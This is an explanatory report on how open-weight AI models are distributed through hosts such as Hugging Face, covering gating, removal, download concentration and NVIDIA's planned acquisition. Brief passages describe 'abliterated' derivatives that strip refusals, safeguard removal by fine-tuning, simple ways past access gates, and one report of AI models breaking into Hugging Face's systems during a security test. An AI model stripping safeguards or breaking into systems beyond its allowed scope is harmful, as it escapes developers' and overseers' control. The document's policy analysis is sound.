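# Controlling Access to Open-Weight AI Models Through Hosting Platforms

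## Open-weight models and how their files reach users

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. The files are very large, and users download most of them from a handful of model hosts, which are platforms that store and distribute model files. The best known is Hugging Face. Each model on a host has its own repository, a page and folder that hold its files, description and version history.

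Because a few hosts handle so many downloads, a host is a point of control, a place in the distribution chain where one organisation can restrict access for many users. It can use gating, which requires users to log in, accept terms, submit information or get the publisher's approval before they download a model. It can also use removal, which means deleting or disabling a repository so that it no longer serves the files. The effectiveness of both measures depends a good deal on how the files are made, moved and stored.

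### Weights, and what publishing them permits

A language model consists of a short program and a long list of numbers, called parameters. The program specifies the multiplications and additions a computer performs on a piece of text, and the parameters determine the output. Training is very expensive and adjusts the parameters little by little until the outputs are useful. Someone who gets the file of trained parameters doesn't need to repeat this process. They can run the model in private, study it, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) and pass copies on.

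Licences legally limit some of this. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released its model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly anything. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, set stricter terms for its Kimi K3. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. But a licence is only a legal condition, and the file works just as well for someone who ignores it. "Open-weight" also means less than "open source", which on the stricter definitions requires information about the training data too. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous paper based on Hugging Face's download history, reports that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

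Users can also access a model without downloading it, through an inference service. A company runs the model on its own hardware and sells or gives access to the outputs, so the user never holds the weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) explain that the operator can monitor requests, limit their number, block a user at any time and change the model without notice. Someone who runs a model locally can keep the same version for as long as they like, and outsiders have little or no means of monitoring its use. Many models are available both ways. Zhipu publishes GLM-5.2 and also sells access to it, and seven providers were already selling access to Kimi K3 when Willison wrote about the release of its weights.

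### The main hosts

Hugging Face says its platform, the Hub, hosts over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million small applications. The Hub began in 2019 by distributing versions of two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, and has since become the main place where developers worldwide publish weights. ModelScope, launched by Alibaba, is its Chinese counterpart. It hosts over 10,000 models, including some of the largest of Chinese origin, according to *P2P accelerated AI model downloads* (2026) from Dragonfly, a file-distribution software project. Model developers usually put their source code and instructions on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and the weights elsewhere. Civitai specialises in image generation, and much of what its users share is small add-on files that teach a model a particular style or character.

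In July 2026, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal wrote in *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, that a host decides what information to show about a model's origin, which security checks to run on uploaded files, and which access restrictions to offer or enforce. The developer controls training and release, and whoever builds a product on the model controls deployment.

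### One model's route from developer to user

GLM-5.2, for example, appeared on Hugging Face on 16 June 2026, according to NVIDIA's model catalogue entry *GLM-5.2-FP8*. The model's GitHub page, the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026), has instructions and a table of links to the weights, which are hosted on Hugging Face and ModelScope.

The developer has the first chance to refuse access, by not publishing the model, and only this refusal leaves outsiders with nothing to copy. To publish, the developer opens a repository and uploads the files. Hugging Face's *Xet is on the Hub* describes how its upload software cuts the data into chunks of about 64 kilobytes, discards duplicates and bundles the rest into blocks of about 64 megabytes. The host can also refuse at this stage. It issues the necessary write token (a temporary digital pass) only to an account with permission to change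 that repository, and it limits file size. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* recommends files under 200 GB and rules out any over 500 GB. Zhipu split GLM-5.2 into files of about 5.4 GB.

Hosts borrow the repository format from Git, the version-tracking system that programmers use. Copying a Git repository normally downloads its entire history, so each revision of a terabyte model would add another terabyte to the download. Hugging Face's *Xet* explains that repositories avoid this by keeping only small pointer files, while the data sits in remote storage. Hugging Face (2024) reported in November 2024 that this storage was with Amazon, in a single region of the eastern United States. Amazon could therefore also refuse service, though its customer is Hugging Face, not the person downloading.

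The company delivered files through Amazon's CloudFront, a network of servers in more than 400 locations that keep temporary copies of files near the people requesting them. A user in Jakarta therefore need not download the whole file from Virginia. Very large files do not cache well, which is one reason to split them. The network's operator could refuse to carry the traffic, and an internet provider could block the host's address.

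Most users see none of this. They type the repository's name, "zai-org/GLM-5.2", into a program that runs models, and a software library fetches the files. On Hugging Face this library is huggingface_hub, and the company's *Using Xet Storage* notes that its popular transformers library uses huggingface_hub to download files.

1. The library requests a read token from the Hub. The token covers one repository and one version, and it expires. Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* lists the possible refusals: error 401 for a missing or invalid login, 403 for insufficient permission, 404 for a repository or version that does not exist.
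2. With the token, the library requests a map of each file from the storage service. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* describes the reply, an ordered list of pieces with short-lived signed links, each valid only for the stretches of data it names. The library fetches the pieces, checks their lengths and joins them in order.

The host has the most control here. Because tokens and links both expire, a host that closed a repository during a long transfer could probably stop the transfer at the next renewal.

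The library stores downloaded files in a cache, an ordinary folder on the user's machine. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* states that the library keeps earlier versions when a new one arrives and never deletes anything automatically. The next time it starts, the library checks the Hub for a newer version, and if the request times out (after ten seconds by default), it uses the cached copy. The user can stop all calls to the Hub, including this check, with the setting HF_HUB_OFFLINE, described in Hugging Face's *Environment variables*. In a forum thread, *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, a user running models on a machine with no network connection reports that the cached files and this setting are enough.

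The host's control over a copy of a model ends when the download finishes. Removing the model from a repository stops new downloads there but does not delete or disable existing copies. Anyone who has a copy can put it on another host or a private server as a mirror, a copy kept outside the original repository. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, treats this lack of control as the basic difficulty, since developers cannot recall weights after release and users can bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

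### Size and bandwidth

The size of a model file follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Bits per parameter is the precision with which the file stores each number. Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits, and increasingly at 8. The figures below are for a model of 750 billion parameters and assume a constant connection speed of one gigabit per second.

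| Precision | File size | Time for one download | Data moved by 10,000 downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.5 TB | 200 minutes | 15 PB |
| 8 bits | 750 GB | 100 minutes | 7.5 PB |
| 4 bits | 375 GB | 50 minutes | 3.75 PB |

(A terabyte, TB, is a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte, PB, is a thousand terabytes.)

Actual file sizes are close to the formula's estimates. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* gives the exact count as 753,329,940,480 parameters, somewhat above the developer's headline figure of 744 billion. Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, an 8-bit version with image input added, takes up about 757 GB. The formula is less accurate for the 4-bit version, FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, which takes up about 410 GB. This is larger than the formula's estimate, partly because FriendliAI left some layers at 16 bits. The formula can also be used to calculate the average number of bits per parameter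 from a file's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits each.

The last column of the table shows why specialised hosts exist. Storing 750 GB costs $9 a month at the $12 per terabyte per month that Hugging Face charges for extra public storage. Sending those files to 10,000 people means transferring 7.5 petabytes, which would cost $375,000 at an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte. Spread evenly over thirty days, the transfer would fill 23 one-gigabit-per-second lines. For comparison, Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024) reported that the company then stored just over 30 petabytes in total.

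A university group cannot serve model files at this scale from its own web server, and general code hosting does not solve the problem. GitHub's *New File Size Limits* (2013) announced that the site would reject files above a hard limit because Git handles large binary files poorly. Heavy downloading strains even specialised hosts. Dragonfly describes a cluster in which every machine fetched its own copy of a model, downloading 26 TB in total from a single hub, and notes that hubs throttle heavy users. It proposes that the machines pass pieces of the model to one another.

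Developers use so few hosts partly because of software. When a popular library downloads from one host by default, publishing anywhere else means extra work for every user. Bandwidth alone probably does not explain the pattern, since any large cloud company could carry the traffic.

### Storing a model and running it

Storing a model takes disk space, but running it at a useful speed takes fast memory attached to specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which is far more expensive for a big model. As a rough guide, Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed to run a model at about 20% more than the model's own size. The 8-bit GLM-5.2 fits on a one-terabyte drive, but Baseten specifies eight data-centre GPUs to run its version and warns that the weights do not fit on four. Solaiman and colleagues priced NVIDIA's H200, one suitable GPU, at about $32,000 in 2025,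 so eight would cost about $256,000, not including the server.

A small model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter and runs on a personal computer. Compression also lets larger models run on less powerful hardware, usually with some loss of quality. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, for example, includes versions compressed to as little as a nominal 1 bit per parameter.

Storing a model requires less hardware than running it, which affects a host's power over access. Most people could not run the largest models even if they had the files. They use inference services instead, which are not directly affected when a host removes the files. But keeping a mirror requires no GPUs, so someone with a spare drive can preserve a model in an evening even if they cannot run it.

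### Derivative models and file hashes

Anyone who has the weights can alter them and publish the result as a derivative model. Some people train the model further or merge it with another. Others quantise it, which means compressing it by storing its weights at lower precision. Derivatives appear quickly and in large numbers. Hugging Face lists 63 quantised derivatives of GLM-5.2 on the page for one compressed version, harmya-modal's *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes the people and firms who make derivatives as a new layer between the original developers and the users.

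Some derivatives are made to remove the original model's refusals. They are often labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration is a technique that edits out the internal pattern behind a refusal. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports thousands of these models on Hugging Face. Each derivative has its own repository, often under an account unconnected to the original developer, so removing the original does not remove its derivatives, and the host must deal with them separately.

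Hosts and users identify a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and in practice no two different files produce the same hash. A user can therefore check that a mirror's copy matches what the developer published, whoever runs the mirror, and a host can detect an exact re-upload of a file it has removed.

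Comparing hashes identifies little beyond exact copies of a file. An example in Hugging Face's storage documentation shows a 440 MB model file before and after someone renamed a few of its internal labels. The file size is exactly the same, but the hashes are completely different. Fine-tuning or quantisation also changes the hash completely. To trace a derivative to its source, *Economies of Open Intelligence* had to follow the parent models listed for it, and it counted a model as an original when it found no parent on record.

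## How concentrated model distribution is and who owns the largest host

Removing a model from a host greatly restricts access if nearly everyone downloads from that host, but has very little effect if people have several other places to look. The effect therefore depends on host concentration, the extent to which a few hosts serve most downloads. The best-known figures instead measure publisher concentration, the extent to which a few models and accounts receive most of the downloads on one host. The two are easy to confuse, but a high level of one is not evidence of a high level of the other.

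### What one host's data can show

Measuring how concentrated downloads are among hosts would require comparable logs from every host, because one host's logs don't show its share of all downloads. Suppose host A serves 900 of every 1,000 downloads worldwide, host B serves the other 100, and one publisher accounts for 30% of the downloads on A. If people then move to B until each host serves 500, and those who leave A have the same tastes as those who stay, the publisher's share of A's downloads is still 30%. A's logs would show that its traffic had fallen, but not whether people had switched to B or stopped downloading models.

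Model counts give a rough measure of concentration. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the chip maker's announcement of the purchase discussed below, reports more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies on Hugging Face. ModelScope has over 10,000 models, or roughly one for every 300 on Hugging Face. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because most Hugging Face repositories have hardly any users, while ModelScope carries GLM-5.2 and other large Chinese models that many people want. Still, probably no other general host comes close to Hugging Face outside China.

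Hosts are only one way to get a model. Just under 30% of enterprises get models through a hub or marketplace, while most go directly to a cloud company or an AI developer, according to Futurum research reported by CIO Dive. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models, which users cannot download, account for about 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Hugging Face can therefore dominate open-weight model hosting and still affect only a modest part of all AI use.

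### How *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts downloads

The most detailed data on publisher concentration come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The version under journal review is anonymous, but the first version lists nine authors, four of whom work at Hugging Face. This explains their access to the company's internal logs, which cover more than the 30 days of downloads per model that the public can see. Their affiliation is also a reason to treat the data with some care, because Hugging Face has an interest in how concentrated its platform looks.

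The weekly logs run from June 2020 to August 2025. A download counts at most once per user, per model, per day, so a program that fetches the same model every five minutes adds only one to the day's total. The analysis excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removes over a million of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but only 2.4% of the downloads.

Hired annotators recorded finer details, such as how a model was made, for the 200 most downloaded models of each week. Over 265 weeks, the 53,000 places on these lists went to only 2,875 different models, which stayed in the top 200 for about 18 weeks on average. These models are about 0.15% of those on the Hub and account for 49.6% of all downloads.

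Some of this popularity comes from automatic downloads. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads a small old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test a change to the code. To reduce the effect of such traffic, the main figures count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. A six-month limit gave the same trends in a sharper form. With no limit, models from the BERT era stayed near the top for years, which the paper interprets as a sign of automatic downloads more than deliberate choice. The one-year rule goes by the age of the repository, so an old model that is uploaded again counts as new. This is presumably why Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, is the second most downloaded "new" model of 2024–25.

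The paper gives the total as 2.2 billion downloads in its abstract and discussion but 1.7 billion in its introduction. Neither version of the paper explains the difference. Both versions contain both numbers, so the difference did not come from revision. Dropping the unpopular models cannot explain it either, because the larger total is for the smaller set of models. The introduction may have kept an older count. The total is best read as "around two billion", and the shares below probably do not depend on it much.

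Two other limits matter more for the control of access. First, the data cover only models that were still public at the time of collection. They exclude any model that Hugging Face or a publisher had removed, renamed or made private, along with its past downloads, so the logs cannot be used to measure how popular a removed model had been. Second, each download counts the same, whatever the model can do. In 2025 the mean size of a downloaded model was 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was 406 million, and models that generate text made up about a fifth of downloads in the annotated group. Many of the others were small models that classify text or recognise images, which are of little concern to regulators. A download by an inference service also counts once, even if the service then runs the model for a million people.

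### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest few, such as the top ten publishers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use when they assess mergers, takes every publisher into account. It is the sum of squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one publisher's share of downloads, written as a fraction. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. With four publishers at 25% each, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. With one at 70% and three at 10% each, the index is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. A monopoly scores 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized publishers that would produce the same score, which is four in the first example and about two in the second.

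The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole group of publishers and is 0 when all shares are equal. To calculate it, each publisher's share is compared with every publisher's share, including its own, and the average gap is divided by twice the average share. If four publishers have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, there are 16 comparisons. Six have a gap of 60 points and the rest have none, so the average gap is 22.5 points. Twice the average share is 50, so the coefficient is 22.5 ÷ 50 = 0.45.

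| Hypothetical host | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Four publishers at 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |
| One at 70%, three at 10% each | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| The same four, plus 96 with no downloads | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The last row shows why the Gini coefficient is of limited use here. Anyone can open a repository, and most repositories have almost no users, so the coefficient for a real host will be close to 1 almost regardless of how usage is divided among the top publishers. The HHI better indicates whether a few publishers dominate.

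### Shifts between publishers and countries

Before late 2022, a few American companies dominated downloads from Hugging Face. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60%, and the top 100 publishers had over 90%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) values of around 0.3 and 0.6 for 2021 but does not make clear which is for countries and which is for publishers. The 0.6 must be for countries, because the index can never exceed the largest single share. A value of 0.6 for publishers would require one publisher to have at least 60% of downloads, more than Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had together, whereas the United States did have over 60%.

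The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 made downloads less concentrated. Models of its type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year, and thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own variations. The share of downloads from publishers outside the top 20 grew from about 20% to over 50%. Companies' share fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share from individual users with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%.

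Concentration started to rise again in 2025 but is still far below its 2021 level. The paper shows the later HHI values only on a chart, so the figure here is a rough calculation from its list of top publishers. For models published between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten largest publishers had 53% of downloads and the HHI was about 0.05. That is equivalent to about twenty publishers of equal size, compared with about three in 2021.

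The countries changed places too:

| Publisher's location | All downloads, 2020–2025 | Models new in Aug 2024–Aug 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with no listed affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

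Both columns use the one-year rule. Two Chinese publishers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, account for 14 of China's 17 percentage points. The logs also exclude downloads from ModelScope, so they probably understate the use of Chinese models within China.

In the recent year, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. It trains no models but repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, bring the repackagers' total to 24%. The table credits downloads to the group that uploaded the file. Germany has only 0.4% in the table, but becomes one of the prominent countries when the paper instead credits the developer of the original model. A likely reason is that people get a German company's image models mostly through other people's repackaged copies.

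The counting method affects how to read a figure that circulated in 2026, which put the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads at 41%. Some of the increase from 17% may be real, since Chinese developers kept releasing strong models, but a different way of counting could produce nearly all of it. More than half of the downloads in the table's right-hand column belong to users and groups with no assigned country. If those are excluded, China's share of the same downloads becomes 40% and the American share 37%. Crediting derivative models to their original developers would probably change the figure again. The 17% and 41% figures are comparable only if both use the same denominator and the same rule for derivative models.

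The host tends to become a more important point of control as downloads spread over many publishers. A government could have dealt directly with the three companies that once supplied half of all downloads, but it can't do that with hundreds of thousands of individual uploaders, many of them anonymous and in unknown countries. Hugging Face deals with all of them, and it grew from 1.88 million models in the 2025 data to over 3 million in September 2026.

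### What keeps users on one host

Software defaults are probably the strongest cause. The huggingface_hub library looks for models on Hugging Face unless the user changes one setting. Few people have a reason to change it, and many scripts, tutorials and automatic tests assume the default. Old models still appear in the download logs because software set up years ago keeps fetching them from Hugging Face, whether or not anyone uses the result. An organisation that wanted to leave would first have to find and edit every script that relies on the default.

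Free hosting is another reason. Hugging Face charges publishers for public storage only beyond an allowance, and it doesn't charge them for downloads. The bandwidth for 10,000 downloads of a large model could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, as calculated earlier, and a new host would have to pay this before it had any customers. Alibaba backs ModelScope, but a university or a volunteer group would struggle to offer the same terms, at least for the largest models.

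Search matters most to publishers who are not yet known. Nobody can browse 3 million models, so people rely on search results and lists of popular models. Publishers upload their models where users already search, which draws more users to the same host. A rival host with a better search tool would still have fewer models to find. Search hardly matters for a famous model such as GLM-5.2, because anyone who wants it can follow the links on its GitHub page to either of two hosts.

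A derivative model's page links to its parent, and the parent's page lists its derivatives, so a user whose computer can't hold the original can find a compressed version in a couple of clicks. In the annotated group, 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from the original. Someone who copies a model to another host gets the files but loses these links unless the makers of the derivatives move too.

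Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than others. The maintainers of a popular library could change its default address in an afternoon, and several cloud companies could afford the storage and bandwidth. Search traffic and links are harder to get, because a host attracts them only if many people already use it, and nobody gains much by being the first to move.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

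Until now Hugging Face, which runs this central host, has been an independent company. On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders in cash and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a summary of NVIDIA's filing with the US securities regulator. The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

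The purchase may be intended to protect NVIDIA's chip sales. The fund manager Jed Ellerbroek estimates in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* that about 70% of NVIDIA's revenue comes from seven large companies, several of which are developing their own chips. Cheap and plentiful open-weight models would give NVIDIA a wider range of customers, since whoever runs the models needs chips. On this view, NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason to keep model hosting open, but less reason to be neutral about which chips the models run on.

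In the announcement, Huang pledges that Hugging Face will remain "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and will support open models from every developer. He also pledges that users will choose their own models, software, cloud companies, inference services and chips, and will not have to use NVIDIA hardware to build on the platform or deploy models through it.

The pledges mostly cover what users may do and omit much of what a host decides for them. Huang does not mention search results or the ranking of models, although NVIDIA describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with over 500 models there. NVIDIA could also keep its promise not to make its chips compulsory while making them the default or giving them the best-tested software. The announcement does not cover the rules for gating and removal, whether storage will stay free, or how long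 the promises hold. It also does not mention the download logs, which the Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra told Axios would let NVIDIA see which models and designs are gaining ground weeks before the news media report it. Competitors who publish on Hugging Face would be supplying that information to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA would also acquire Hugging Face's software and could then set its defaults. Besides huggingface_hub and transformers, Hugging Face maintains libraries for image generation and datasets, and much of the field's code depends on them. The maintainers decide which chips to support first, how quickly to accept a competitor's improvements and which host the libraries download files from by default. If they were slow to accept patches for a rival's chip, it would be hard to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

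Owning the host also carries regulatory risk. In the same filing, NVIDIA warned investors that government restrictions on open models could affect Hugging Face, which it is buying. According to Fortune (2026), Huang and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, both signed an open letter urging the US government to support open models rather than restrict them.

### The antitrust inquiry

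The US Justice Department is looking into the deal. Reuters reported on 28 October 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were asking whether the deal would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether NVIDIA could use Hugging Face to hurt its rivals. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, adds that the department and NVIDIA declined to comment and that Hugging Face did not respond. CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not what officials were asking, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

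The department was already investigating NVIDIA's sales practices and its stakes in other companies, in a case that began under President Biden. According to reports in September, it was also examining a $20 billion deal in which NVIDIA licensed the technology of the chip maker Groq and hired its top executives, including whether NVIDIA chose that form to avoid a merger review. Questions of this kind may never lead to a lawsuit, but they could still affect the outcome, because the department can ask for conditions in return for letting a merger proceed. Unlike a company blog post, a condition on ranking or on access for rival chips would be binding on NVIDIA.

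The deal was still pending in early December. Huang left as NVIDIA's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Delangue said these changes had not derailed the plan, and the companies still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), published on 4 December.

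### Whether users could leave

The main reply to fears of favouritism is that it would make Hugging Face less valuable to NVIDIA. The platform is valuable because almost everyone uses it, including the customers of rival chip makers. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, told Axios that keeping the platform neutral is what "retains the developers". If NVIDIA abused its position, developers could move their files elsewhere and keep using Hugging Face's main libraries, which have a licence that lets anyone copy and modify the code. NVIDIA can also afford to improve the platform. An analyst at Futurum told CIO Dive that investment in reliability and testing might ease security worries, which grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July during a cybersecurity test.

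The code is easy to copy, and a well-funded competitor could copy the most popular models within weeks. Major developers are in the strongest position, and some, like Zhipu, already publish on two hosts. An overt attempt to shut out a rival's models or chips would probably fail, and would come at a bad time for a company already under investigation.

The threat of leaving does much less to deter favouritism that users can't see. A developer whose model drops from third to ninth in a search can't tell whether the formula changed or people lost interest. Small publishers would notice last and have the most to lose by moving, because they depend on search and on links to other repositories. A copied library also needs people to maintain it, and until other programs adopt the copy, their users will keep downloading from the original address. A competitor can keep its download figures from NVIDIA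 only by publishing elsewhere and giving up the audience.

If the deal closes, the platform's neutrality will depend on how NVIDIA judges its own interests and on any conditions regulators impose. Outsiders would need data on rankings and default settings to check whether the platform is neutral, and Huang did not promise any in his announcement.

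## How gated downloads work and what they can enforce

Hugging Face provides the login and request form for gated models and restricts access to their files. The publisher decides whether to gate a model, what to ask applicants and whether to check their answers. Under the default settings, nobody checks the answers.

### Setting up a gate and getting through it

Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a guide for publishers and users, describes the procedure. A new repository is open until its publisher changes the settings.

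1. The publisher switches on access requests and chooses automatic approval (the default) or manual approval.
2. The publisher can write a notice and add questions to the request form, such as a text box, a checkbox, a menu of purposes or a list of countries.
3. The user logs in to a Hugging Face account, opens the model's page in a browser and agrees to share a username and email address with the publisher. Any extra questions appear here too.
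4. With automatic approval, the user gets access immediately. With manual approval, the request waits until the publisher accepts or rejects it.
5. The user downloads the files. In a browser the login is enough, but a script must also send a token that identifies the user's account.

Approval always goes to one person, so a laboratory with twenty members needs twenty requests. But Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes a paid option that lets a publisher approve someone for a whole set of repositories, including any the publisher adds later. This is convenient, but a publisher could approve people for a model that it has not built yet and that may be much more capable.

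Publishers can also check applicants outside the Hugging Face Hub. When Meta first released Llama 2, people had to apply on Meta's own website. A publisher can collect Hugging Face usernames on such a site, check the applicants by any method it likes, and use a script to approve them on the Hub.

The publisher can download a list of everyone who has applied, with each person's username, full name as shown on the Hub, email address, and the status and time of their request. The list does not record which files a person took or what they did with them. The guide sets no limit on how long the publisher may keep the list.

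A publisher can withdraw access at any time without notice, even if it was granted automatically. Rejected users cannot apply again, but Hugging Face has since added a milder option, a reset, which cancels the approval and lets the user accept the terms and reapply. A reset would suit a publisher who has changed the terms. Either way, the user can no longer download from that repository, but any copy they have already downloaded still works.

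### What different gates keep out

| Gate | What it establishes | Simplest way past it |
|---|---|---|
| Click to accept terms | Someone agreed to them | Click |
| Email address | The person has an account and an address | Open another account |
| Country exclusion | Where the internet connection appears to be | Connect through another country |
| Checked identity | Who the applicant is | Borrow an approved person's account |
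| Institutional approval | An employer or university vouches for the applicant | Deceive the institution, or join it |

On Hugging Face, the first two come together, because even the simplest gate shares an email address.

Requiring users to click to accept a licence does little to keep anyone out, but it has some legal use. It makes the licence a condition of the download, and users can't easily claim later that they never saw the terms. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, for example, lets people use, modify and pass on a DNA-analysis model only if they comply with the terms. To enforce the terms after the download, the publisher has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and take them to court in a country where that is possible. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* cites alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models in China.

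Longer forms are not necessarily stricter. Hugging Face's *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, an empty repository that demonstrates the feature, requires applicants to hold a certificate in research training. If a publisher copied this form and left approval on automatic, anyone who submitted it would get the files, even without a certificate. A manual reviewer could ask to see the certificate, but at ten minutes each, 5,000 applications would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person.

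The country exclusion covers only the European Union (EU) and is meant for models whose licences prohibit distribution there. It works only on a model that already has a gate. Hugging Face judges location by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN) that exits outside the EU. The guide describes no similar block for other countries, so a publisher who wanted to exclude one would have to review requests manually and mostly trust what applicants put on the form. The EU block is probably more useful as evidence that the publisher tried to respect its own licence than as a barrier.

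Identity checks are harder to evade, but they don't show what someone plans to do. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends verified access for some scientific content but warns that approved users may share their credentials, impostors may fake them, and institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff.

Gating a model doesn't mean it is safe. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that anyone who accepted the conditions could download a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed.

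### How common gating is

Very few downloads go through a gate. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, annotators checked whether each of the most downloaded models had one, and separated gates that required only a username and email address from those with further terms or questions. In 2025, the simpler gates accounted for 2.4% of downloads and the more demanding ones for 1.2%, a total of 3.6%. Meta's Llama models are the best-known gated models.

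The paper's claim that gating is on the rise holds if 2025 is compared with all earlier years combined, but the simpler kind had a larger share in 2024, at 3.3%, than in 2025. The annotators did not record whether approval was automatic or manual, so the figures do not show how often a person reviewed requests. Since automatic approval is the default and manual review is slow, the share with any human check is probably well below 3.6%.

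The figures also overstate how much gates restrict access. A gate covers only one repository, and a derivative of a gated model has its own repository, which is open by default. One such derivative, a compressed version of Llama 3.2, was the sixth most downloaded recent model in the same data.

### Verified access for high-risk models

Several proposals would use stricter gates for a small number of models. *Beyond the Binary* recommends staged release, in which most models stay open and developers restrict those that exceed a defined safety threshold. Credentialed researchers could still download a restricted model if it has clear scientific value. The report cites as examples dbGaP, a US archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, a British store of volunteers' medical data. Both vet users and require them to keep the data secure. Researchers who do not need the weights could work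 in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment with a model but not copy it.

The report acknowledges that these arrangements need ongoing funding and staff, and it raises the question of whether some future models will be too dangerous for any form of open release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes no open release of weights for models in its highest tier.

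Most such proposals don't make clear who should do the vetting. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expects hosts and the companies that deploy models to take over "know-your-customer" checks, the identity checks that banks run on their clients, because users no longer have to go through the developer to use a model. This would be a large change for Hugging Face, which now leaves vetting to publishers. Checking all 18 million of its users would be very expensive. Checking only those who apply for a few dangerous models would be much cheaper, but someone would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to require it.

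The most detailed plans for managed access are in biology. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), developers of biological models often release them openly by default, without deliberately assessing the risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, proposes four levels of risk. Developers would fully release only tools at the lowest level. At the other three, users would have to show a legitimate purpose, and the requirements would be lighter for people who used the tool through a server than for those who downloaded the weights.

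Gating the weights may not be enough to control access to a model. If the code and training data are public, a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. The developer then has to restrict the data as well, or rely on the cost of training to deter people.

Google DeepMind gates the weights of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Anyone can use a version of the model on Google's servers, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can get the weights. According to the request form, Google's *AlphaFold 3*, the company aims to reply in two to three working days, grants access at its "sole discretion" and forbids the use of weights obtained from anyone else. Boston University provides the software on its shared computing cluster but directs users to Google's form for the weights.

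If Google usually meets that target, AlphaFold 3 shows that a company can vet applicants for a popular scientific model without making them wait months. It is weaker evidence that vetting prevents misuse, because the non-commercial condition also protects Google's business, and a malicious applicant with a university post might well pass.

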